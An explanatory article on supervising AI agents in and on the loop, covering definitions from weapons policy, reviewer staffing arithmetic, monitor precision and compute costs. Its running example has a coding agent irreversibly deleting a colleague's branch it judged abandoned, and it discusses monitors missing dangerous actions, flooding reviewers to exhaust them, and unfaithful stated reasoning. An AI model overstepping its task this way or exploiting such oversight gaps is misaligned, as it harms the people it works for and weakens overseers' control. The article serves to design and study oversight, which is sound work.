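# Human oversight of AI agents in real time: reviewers, computing costs, and supervision in and on the loop

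## What in the loop and on the loop mean for an AI agent

Human oversight of AI agents means checking, correcting and stopping AI systems while they act. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, browse websites or send messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. An agent's mistake may change a database before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. Companies that build or use agents therefore assign people to oversee them, either in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can stop or correct it. A human is out of the loop when the agent runs with nobody in a position to step in.

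Engineers and soldiers used the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" long before AI agents existed, and the people who use them have never agreed on a single meaning for either.

### One session, supervised twice

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a tax error on the checkout page and put the fix live. The agent reads twelve files, edits one, runs a test script, deletes an old branch (a separate line of work on the same code) from the company's shared code server, and deploys the new version to customers. Each of these sixteen actions is a tool call, such as a shell command or a web request. Between calls, the model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and at one point it writes that the branch looks abandoned. Everything the agent read, wrote and did in the session makes up its trajectory. The branch held the only copy of three days of a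 colleague's unfinished work, but this fact appears nowhere in the files.

With the developer in the loop, the software shows sixteen permission prompts, each a request to allow or refuse one tool call. Twelve are for reading files, and the fifteenth is for the deletion. The developer can take as long as they like to decide and loses nothing by refusing. But the prompt shows only one line, which doesn't mention the colleague's work, so the developer has to know about it already or go and look. If the developer is away at lunch for an hour, the session waits until they return.

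With the developer on the loop, the agent's commands run while the developer watches. The deletion takes a second or so, which is too fast for anyone to read the command and interrupt it. The developer can still stop the deployment if the build takes a few minutes and they notice the deletion in that time. Someone watching the whole session also sees the sequence of events, which is easy to lose track of when approving single commands. The remark about an abandoned branch was a warning, and an attentive reader could have stopped the agent there. If the developer goes to lunch, the fix goes live and the branch is deleted while nobody is watching.

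### Four questions that sort the arrangements

The session came out differently on four points, and asking about those points is more reliable than asking which label a vendor has chosen.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the action wait for a person? | Yes | No | No |
| What does the person review? | Usually one tool call, sometimes a plan | The trajectory as it grows, or alerts about it | At most the result |
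| How soon can the person intervene? | Before the action | While the agent works, after some actions have run | After the work is over |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The agent stays stopped | The agent carries on | The agent carries on |

The table shows the person's role in the process, but not whether they can do it well. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and found four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. They add that intervention is meaningful only if the other three are already in place. The developer with the one-line prompt had control and plenty of time, but lacked the knowledge.

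Oversight is often limited by how much a supervisor can observe. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's chain of thought, tool choices, tool arguments, plans, exchanges with other modules and generated content. This material arrives faster than a person can meaningfully review it. The supervisor is usually also the user, who is trying to get a job done. Mitchell and colleagues connect this double role with approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

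So companies add monitors, which are automated systems, usually other AI models, that read an agent's actions and flag or block some of them. A blocking monitor must clear an action before it runs, whereas an after-the-fact monitor reads actions or whole sessions once they have happened. Passing a flagged action or session to a person is called escalation. In the tax-fix session, a blocking monitor might let the twelve file reads through and hold the deletion for the developer, who would then face one prompt instead of sixteen. Some monitors read the chain of thought as well as the commands, which can expose a bad plan before any command carries it out. However, Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, so this evidence needs to be treated with care.

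### From gun sights to weapons law

The oldest of the phrases, "human in the loop", comes from missile fire control. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched archives of engineering literature and found its first clear published use in a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory, though the idea was in print by 1954. The loop was a control loop, in which an operator sees an error on a display and corrects it, and the machine returns a new error. Two researchers of the period, Birmingham and Taylor, wanted the operator's part to be as simple as an amplifier's, because people vary in ways that make the mathematics unreliable. They used "in the loop" to mean the human component, and treated watching the machine for safety as a separate job.

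Anderson and Fort think the tension between the person as a part of the system and the person as its overseer has never gone away. Permission prompts support their view fairly well, since a developer who clicks "allow" sixteen times in a session may be acting more as a part than as an overseer.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out a scale of ten levels of automation in their work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. At level seven, it does the whole job and then reports what it did. The scale separates approval from veto, which the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" tend to blur.

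"On the loop" came much later. The earliest use that Anderson and Fort found is from 2000 and concerns people touching virtual museum objects through force-feedback devices. By 2011 the phrase referred to people monitoring software that plans drone missions, and a 2012 paper used it for people who actively guide such planners. "Out of the loop" is older. In 1963 Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, already treated "man out of the loop" as a catchphrase.

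Lawyers still cite definitions from the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input or interaction. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on Pentagon policy, cites this text for the meaning of "in the loop" but defines the term much more loosely itself, as a degree of direct human involvement.

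Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as out of the loop if its supervision was so limited that it made no practical difference. Most later users of the terms have dropped this condition. A footnote cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, for the view that an operator who merely rubber-stamps engagements provides no effective oversight. A wide definition suited Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, but Thurnher agreed with it on this point.

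The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses its own terms rather than the loop phrases, though those phrases appear in other US military documents, such as those on nuclear weapons and on targeting. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it. Operator-supervised weapons, which the 2012 version called "human-supervised", are a subclass of autonomous weapons that let a person step in and end an engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text drops the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of autonomous weapons but then defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect on the meaning.

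The directive's 2023 vocabulary may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews to follow. That deadline fell no later than the end of September 2026.

In Europe, the phrases entered AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission. According to Anderson and Fort, the group's 2019 ethics guidelines define "in the loop" as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and "on the loop" as the ability to intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. The group added "human in command", the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The Commission's website presents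 all three as ways to ensure proper oversight but does not define them.

### Where the definitions collide

The tax-fix session can get different labels under these texts' definitions. A developer who watches every step, ready to interrupt, is on the loop under Human Rights Watch's definition because the agent needs no command to proceed. The same developer could count as in the loop under the European expert group's definition, which requires only the ability to intervene in every decision cycle. An engineer who configured the agent's permissions in March and looks at a dashboard in October easily fits the expert group's definition of on the loop. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, that label would depend on whether the engineer can override the agent's actions in time.

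American texts draw the categories differently. By analogy with the Department of Defense's categories, an agent with a developer watching is a supervised autonomous system, whereas "on the loop" suggests it is only partly autonomous. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that distinguishes systems by who initiates the action. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, the doctrine describes current in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and discusses future systems in which AI initiates them with human monitoring. A coding agent initiates nearly all of its own tool calls, even when a person approves every one. By this test, the developer with sixteen prompts was in the loop only when typing the request.

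In machine learning, "human in the loop" has had another meaning since the early 1990s, referring to someone who trains an algorithm, for example by labelling data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that three traditions now meet in the user of an agent, who has aviation's duty to prevent unintended harm and weapons policy's duty to authorise consequential actions, and whose responses are used as training material, as in machine learning. Commercial usage is more varied still. A guide to AI agents by the software company Red Hat lists ten positions, including before, behind, above, over and around the loop. Its examples of both in the loop and on the loop include escalation to a person.

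*Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, says that the meaning of "in the loop" and "on the loop" depends on how narrowly or broadly the speaker draws the loop, and that many speakers don't specify. For an agent, the loop might be one tool call, one task or one software release. If the developer approves only the final deployment, a person is in the loop for the release but not for any deletion the agent later makes. A company could truthfully describe that arrangement as "human in the loop".

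For this reason, the label is most useful when it describes an action, or a class of actions, under a particular set-up. Readers learn very little from it when it describes a product.

### Four hard cases

A permission prompt that times out into approval puts the person on the loop. For example, an agent might ask to delete a branch, wait sixty seconds and proceed if it gets no answer. The pause makes the person appear to be in the loop, but they only have a limited time to veto the action, which is close to level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the prompt timed out into refusal, the person would be in the loop, and their absence would only delay the action. The Department of Defense faced the same choice in its 2012 directive, for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lose contact with their operators. It required designs that prevent the weapon from then selecting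 and engaging targets that an authorised human had not already selected. The timeout default is easy to overlook in a product's settings, but it can determine whether the person is in the loop or on it.

When a user switches on auto-approve, the agent no longer waits for permission before it acts, even though the product can ask for it and its brochure may mention a human in the loop. A user who watches the screen is on the loop, but if the user starts the agent and leaves, nobody is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes the opposite case. The arms company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet by its chief executive's account in 2023, an operator still had to make the final call on each target. The drone could do more alone than its users allowed. A description of an agent's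 features is therefore not enough to tell how anyone supervises it. A user can also sensibly auto-approve only some actions. In the sample session, a standing permission to read files would cut the prompts from sixteen to four, and every risky action would still wait for approval.

Oversight is harder to classify when a person approves a plan but doesn't review its steps. For example, an agent proposes to fix the tax code, test it, tidy up old branches and deploy. The developer agrees, and the agent makes sixteen tool calls without pausing. The developer was in the loop for the plan but was at best on the loop for the steps. How much oversight the approval provides depends on how closely the steps follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

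Military policymakers have considered this question for longer than the software industry has. Under the Department of Defense's directive, a fire-and-forget missile can count as semi-autonomous, though nobody steers it after launch, because an operator chose the target. The operator must choose a specific target or group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model. By the same reasoning, approving "delete the branch tax-fix-2" covers the deletion, but approving "tidy up old branches" leaves the agent to choose the branches. Even a specific approval can become outdated. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the original decision still covers hunting the individual tanks. For autonomous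 weapons that need senior review, the Department of Defense wants engagements to stay within a timeframe and an area that match the operator's intentions, and otherwise to end or wait for new input. Approval of an agent's plan could have similar limits, covering only certain files on one branch for the next half hour, and the agent would have to ask again before doing anything else.

In the last case, an AI model takes the approver's place, with a person as backup. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works roughly this way. Every action that the model checks has to wait for the model's decision. If the model clears the action, the person is on the loop if watching and otherwise out of it. If the model escalates the action, the person is in the loop, provided that the agent stays paused until the person answers. One session therefore contains two or three kinds of supervision,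 and which kind an action gets depends on the model's assessment. If the model classifies the branch deletion as routine housekeeping, the developer will never see a prompt about it.

It would be odd to blame the developer for that. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that such set-ups involve many technical design decisions, that they can fail in ways outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making the human a scapegoat.

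### How fast is "real time"?

Mitchell and colleagues want people to assess an agent's operations in real time, meaning during execution, because tests before release cannot cover everything an agent might do. Red Hat describes only people in the loop as giving input in real time, while those on the loop intervene asynchronously, in response to alerts or dashboards. Across research, product documents and company reports, "real time" can mean anything from milliseconds to about half an hour, and it refers to quite different mechanisms.

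| Typical delay | What does the checking | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A fixed rule or a small automatic filter | The action itself |
| Seconds | An AI model acting as a blocking monitor | The action itself |
| Seconds to minutes | A person answering a prompt while the agent waits | The action itself |
| Seconds to minutes | A person watching the agent work | Later actions in the session |
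| Minutes to half an hour | An after-the-fact monitor that alerts a person | Further harm, and repeats in other sessions |

Two rows with the same delay have different effects because the agent is paused in only one of them. A slow answer to a prompt delays the work, but when a watcher is slow to react, the agent keeps acting in the meantime. At sixteen tool calls a minute, the agent makes eight more calls while a watcher takes thirty seconds to understand a problem.

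How much delay is tolerable depends on the action. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and the same test applies to software with little adjustment. An alert twenty minutes after the agent edits a file is early enough, since the developer can restore the old version. If the agent deploys a faulty fix, an alert twenty minutes later comes after customers have paid the wrong tax, and someone has to arrange refunds. An alert one second after the agent deletes the colleague's branch is already too late.

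## How many reviewers a stream of agent actions needs

An alert only helps if somebody is free to read it. The number of people this takes depends on how many agent sessions run at once, how many actions each session makes in an hour, what share of those actions goes to a person, and how long the person spends on each. Multiplying the four gives the load:

reviewing minutes per hour = sessions × actions per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review

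Dividing the minutes of review needed each hour by 60 gives the number of reviewers required if they all work without a break. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, uses the same relation to set a limit: careful review is possible only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, fits within the reviewing time available.

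### From actions to seats to people

A hypothetical company that runs 1,000 sessions at once, each making 60 tool calls an hour, would generate 60,000 calls an hour. If people had to approve every call and spent ten seconds on each, an hour of calls would take 600,000 seconds to review, enough to keep 167 people working without a break.

Reviewers need some idle time to work well. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping reviewers at or below that level raises the number of seats from 167 to about 240 (167 / 0.7).

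A week has 168 hours. An employee on a 40-hour contract might review for 33 hours a week after holidays, sickness and training, so covering one seat around the clock takes about five people. The company would therefore employ about 1,200 reviewers to supervise 1,000 sessions, or more than one person per agent.

Now suppose the company asks for approval only before irreversible actions, and gives reviewers a full minute for each. Irreversible actions make up 0.8% of all actions in this example, close to a share that Anthropic has reported. The 480 requests an hour would keep eight people constantly busy, so the company would need 12 seats and about 60 employees. Reviewers would have six times as long for each decision as before, and the company would need a twentieth of the staff. But a rule or a monitor has to recognise the irreversible actions, and any that it misses will run without a person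 seeing them.

The reviewers' workload rises in proportion to the agents' speed, so agents ten times as fast would need ten times as many reviewers under either policy, unless the company reviewed a smaller share of their actions.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Idle time looks like waste in a staffing budget, but it keeps the queue short. Requests arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who had nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use those minutes on the three requests that arrive together at five past. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. For one-minute reviews:

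| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute |
| 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 99 minutes |

Going from 90% to 99% busy gets through a tenth more work and makes everyone wait eleven times as long.

A pool of reviewers keeps waits much shorter than one person can, because each request goes to whoever is free. For the 480 one-minute requests an hour, the standard formula for pools gives an average wait of about two seconds with 12 reviewers, 12 seconds with ten and 39 seconds with nine. With eight, the queue grows without limit. A large pool could therefore run well above 70% busy without long waits on an ordinary day, so the case for the 70% figure depends more on reviewers' attention than on waiting times.

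The harm a long queue does depends on whether the reviewer is in the loop or on it. In the loop, an agent stops while its request waits for review and makes no new requests, so the queue limits itself but the company loses speed. If the company hired only enough people to keep 60 reviewers on duty to approve all 60,000 calls an hour, they could clear at most 21,600 an hour, and each session would slow from 60 actions an hour to about 22.

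An agent waiting for an answer can keep working if it has other parts of the task to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have settled alone may delay another that needs a human answer. Having more independent work means an agent loses less by waiting, but in the model it can also lead the agent to ask sooner, which increases demand on the person.

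When reviewers are on the loop, the agents keep acting and the monitor keeps flagging actions at the same rate, however far behind the reviewers are. The time alerts spend waiting for review delays detection. With a 20-minute backlog, an agent that takes 60 actions an hour will take 20 more before anyone opens the alert about it.

### Why most flags are false alarms

The company might let its agents run and have people read only what a monitor flags. Suppose the monitor flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, which is close to figures Anthropic has published. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, each hour has six dangerous actions and 59,994 harmless ones. The monitor flags about five dangerous actions and 240 harmless ones. At three minutes a flag, reading them takes just over 12 hours of work every hour, which requires 18 seats and about 90 employees.

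Only five of those 245 flags are real, so the monitor's precision is about 2%:

precision = real flags ÷ (real flags + false flags) = 5 ÷ (5 + 240)

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most flags are false alarms, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one here. On an eight-hour shift, a reviewer would read about 110 flags, two of them real. The monitor also misses about one dangerous action an hour, and hiring more people to read flags would not catch those.

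The result is sensitive to some assumptions and hardly moves with others:

| Change to the example | Flags an hour | Precision | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 2% | 18 |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 65 | 8% | 5 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 605 | 0.8% | 44 |
| Ten minutes per flag | 245 | 2% | 59 |
| One dangerous action in 1,000 | 290 | 17% | 21 |
| One dangerous action in 100,000 | 240 | 0.2% | 18 |

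Staffing depends mainly on the false-positive rate and the time each flag takes to review. If the agents became ten times as dangerous, the company would need only three more seats, so reviewers' workload is a poor sign of how the agents are behaving. Companies also have an incentive to make their monitors less sensitive, because the wage bill falls the next month while the extra missed actions go unnoticed until one of them causes trouble.

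These calculations assume that flags arrive independently, which is doubtful for a thousand copies of the same model using the same tools. If many flags arrive together, the average load is a poor guide to how many reviewers are needed. Eighteen reviewers working without a break can read 360 flags an hour, 115 more than usually arrive. If a faulty software update caused every session to trip the monitor once, the 1,000 extra flags would take almost nine hours to clear.

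### When approval beforehand pays

Approval before an action is worth having when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the review and the waiting:

p × q × H > r + w

Here p is the chance that the action is dangerous, q is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, r is the cost of the review and w is the loss from the wait. H is only the harm that stopping the action beforehand would avoid and catching it afterwards would not.

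Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a one-minute check costs $1, and the delay costs another 50 cents. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the reviewer stops 80% of the dangerous ones, requiring approval for every action saves money only when H, the average cost of a dangerous action, is above $18,750. When the monitor has flagged an action, the chance that it is dangerous is 2%. A three-minute check plus the same delay costs $3.50, and approval saves money once H exceeds about $220. It therefore makes sense to hold flagged actions for a person even when the stakes are fairly small, but to hold every action only when a typical dangerous one would be very expensive.

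H depends on whether an action can be reversed. It is small for a file edit that a developer can undo, but it is the entire loss for the deleted branch in the tax-fix session. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that consequential actions may be impossible to roll back, which bears on H. It also warns that oversight can cost enough to undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. That cost belongs on the other side of the inequality from H.

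Many actions can be undone only for a limited time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, compares a reviewer's response time with this reversibility window. If an escalation waits in the queue for longer than the window, even the right decision comes too late. For the company above, this means comparing the wait on a bad day with the time available to undo each kind of action.

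Detecting an error takes time even when there is no queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In an hour-long session of 60 actions, that gap would be about 40 actions. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

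An AI model annotated the runs in that study, most of which were short question-answering tasks, so the proportions may differ for long coding sessions. Still, a supervisor who waits for something to look wrong will often be late, and by then the agent may have built more work on the error. H can therefore be larger than it looks for actions that are reversible in principle. The early errors also suggest that a minute of review near the start of a session, for example on the plan, may prevent more harm than a minute near the end.

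*Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that review AI drafts and includes an effect that a reviewer could easily overlook: extra time on one draft lengthens the wait for every other task in line. This waiting cost, w, is low while the team has time to spare and rises as the queue fills, so a draft in a fuller queue has to look more suspicious before a careful check is worthwhile.

According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can already adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. This is sensible on an ordinary busy evening, but it also means that people check the agents least when activity is highest, and a sudden rise in requests may itself be a sign that something has gone wrong.

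### What better sorting is worth

A company can review a smaller share of its agents' work if it has a good way of telling which cases need a person. Often the cheapest signal is the agent's own stated confidence. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted work + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

In *READY or Not*, a study by the data company Scale AI, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this to audits of medical records. They gave 16 agent systems the same 750 cases, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a person. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

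Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when its verdict was wrong. To meet a 76% reliability target with statistical confidence, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases in the test half (147 cases) and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's (111 cases), so GPT-5.4 required about a third more human work.

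Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, since no clinician reviewed these cases for the study. They then calculated how far that figure could fall before each system missed the target. Sonnet 5 would still meet it with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. The assumption also caps reliability at 90%, because no threshold could make the arrangement more reliable than its reviewers. At a target of 85%, every system would have to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

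The two systems' review rates are also hard to compare directly, because a threshold can fall only between confidence levels that a system actually uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate in the half of the cases used to choose thresholds, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases, against MiniMax's 33.9%, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems across a range of targets.

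Their method suits finished work, such as a completed audit, that someone can hold back until a person has reviewed it. It is of little use for actions in the middle of a session, when an intervention changes everything the agent does next. The result is still relevant to staffing, because a company that chooses between two agents by accuracy alone may end up with a much larger review team than it expected.

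### When more review makes things worse

In the formulas so far, a reviewer's accuracy is fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens if it declines with use. Turan, an independent researcher, assembled 125 actions of the kind coding agents take, weighted towards hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score, and every action that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

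That reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

With C set at 25, the reviewer stops 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the system should escalate to let the least danger through:

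| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions run without review when the system escalates too few actions. Escalating too many tires the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives, and an attacker could exploit this by sending many harmless requests.

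Turan says this is a modelling result that follows from the assumed fatigue curve. No human reviewer took part. The formula has no term for rest, so the simulated reviewer never recovers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike any real reviewer.

The mix of actions matters even more. By Turan's labels, two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 in the staffing example. In an almost entirely harmless stream, nearly every extra escalation would tire the reviewer without catching a dangerous action, so the safest share to escalate would probably be far below 64%. The general pattern seems plausible, but a company shouldn't copy the percentages.

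The model makes the staffing options easier to compare. Suppose a reviewer could do 50 good reviews before tiring. A reviewer approving every tool call would handle 250 an hour and reach that limit in 12 minutes. One who checked only irreversible actions would handle 40 an hour and reach it in an hour and a quarter. One who checked only the monitor's flags would handle about 14 an hour and reach it in more than three and a half hours. Reviewers would be busy 70% of the time in all three jobs, so the seat calculation alone would not show this difference.

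Even rested reviewers may disagree about which actions to stop. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in three personas, as a stand-in for human reviewers. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. If human reviewers differ half as much, which actions get stopped depends partly on who is on shift.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of these systems. Oversight is saturated when agents produce more work than reviewers can properly examine. *Flow-by-Flow* measures this with a coverage ratio, the reviewing time available divided by the reviewing time needed. When the ratio is below one, reviewers either skip some outputs or give each one less attention, and they find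 fewer of the errors either way. Hiring and training raise capacity, but more slowly than AI output can grow.

Saturation is easy to miss when reviewers respond by speeding up. With 60 reviewers on a job that needs 167, the coverage ratio is 0.36. The reviewers could leave 64% of calls waiting, which everybody would notice, or they could spend 3.6 seconds on each call instead of ten, and the records would show that a person had approved every action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers fail to slow down when the agent's work becomes more complex. Both are easy to measure, because the software already records when it showed a request and when it got an answer.

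### Fan-out, and the cost of not noticing

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort is roughly how long the operator needs to get it going again. An agent that works for 50 seconds and then needs a ten-second approval has a fan-out of six, so a thousand such sessions need 1,000 ÷ 6, or about 167, busy supervisors. The load formula gave the same number because the two formulas are equivalent.

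Measured fan-out can be low. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't.

Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged several weaknesses in the formula. Interaction effort is mostly thinking, which an observer can't time directly. It also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing, so the formula overestimates how many robots one operator can handle when the fleet is large. A designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. Operators who distrust a robot step in earlier, so the measured neglect time depends partly on the person. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood avoided timing interaction effort directly by measuring fan-out and the robot's activity time, then calculating the effort from those.

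Neglect time is harder to judge for software agents, because a neglected agent can delete a branch while its progress on the task looks healthy. The robots in these experiments visibly make less progress when neglected, because they stop at obstacles or wander off course. A supervisor who judges a software agent's neglect time by its progress will therefore set it too long.

The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine waits for its operator to the bottom of the fraction:

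fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They then measured the waits in a simulation where 12 people each supervised four drones through two half-hour missions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue when several needed help at once, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operator used.

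One version of the software came close to on-the-loop supervision of an agent. It armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically and gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each action. Predicted capacity still fell by 36%. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, which is relevant to the design of dashboards for agent alerts.

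Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell advise caution about applying the figures elsewhere. If supervisors of software agents lost capacity to the same degree, a theoretical fan-out of six would fall to between two and four, and 1,000 sessions would need roughly 260 to 500 people watching at any moment instead of 167.

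## What it costs in computing to watch every action

Instead of paying hundreds of people to watch a thousand sessions, a company can pay for the computing to have an AI monitor read the actions first. The cost depends on how often the monitor runs, how much it reads each time, how much reasoning it writes before its verdict, and the price of the model it uses.

cost of monitoring = runs × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

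Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write and that providers charge for.

### One long session, read three ways

Suppose a coding session has 200 tool calls, and each adds 1,500 tokens to the trajectory, counting the agent's reasoning, the command and the result. The finished trajectory is 300,000 tokens long, so a monitor that reads it once at the end reads 0.3 million tokens. A blocking monitor needs the history to judge each new call. If it rereads everything so far every time, it reads a hundred times as much:

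1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 30.15 million tokens

Caching reduces the price of this repetition. The provider stores its work on text the model has already read and charges less when the model reads the same text again. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the monitor's 0.3 million new tokens and 29.85 million cached tokens together cost as much as about 3.3 million tokens at full price.

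Running the agent has a similar cost, because it also rereads the session before each call. If the agent writes 300 of every 1,500 tokens, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the total cost is equivalent to about 3.6 million full-price tokens.

| When the monitor reads the session so far | Tokens read | Full-price equivalent | Share of the agent's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
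| Once, at the end | 0.3 million | 0.3 million | 8% |
| Every 20 calls | 1.65 million | 0.44 million | 12% |
| Every call | 30 million | 3.3 million | 92% |

These figures assume that the monitor's model costs as much per token as the agent's and that the monitor writes almost nothing. Checking every call then adds 92% to the cost of the session. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also warn in a Google DeepMind paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost. A monitor at a fifth of the price would add 18%. Without the discount for cached text, the same checks would cost more than eight times as much as the agent.

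Reading a session every 20 calls takes little more computing than reading it once at the end, and it can reveal a problem while the session is still running.

Even the wasteful schedule, which checks every call, costs less than a human reviewer. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, the agent's session costs about $11 and the checks add $10. A reviewer paid $60 an hour who spent ten seconds on each of the 200 calls would cost $33. Real sessions can be far smaller. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran 127 short coding sessions that used 16.7 million tokens and cost a total of $16.09. That is about 13 cents a session, which would pay for about eight seconds of the reviewer's time.

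### Delay is a separate cost

A blocking monitor also makes the agent wait. If a verdict with reasoning takes five seconds, checking all 200 calls adds almost 17 minutes to the session. If a one-word verdict takes one second, checking them adds just over three minutes. A monitor that reviews actions after the fact doesn't delay the agent.

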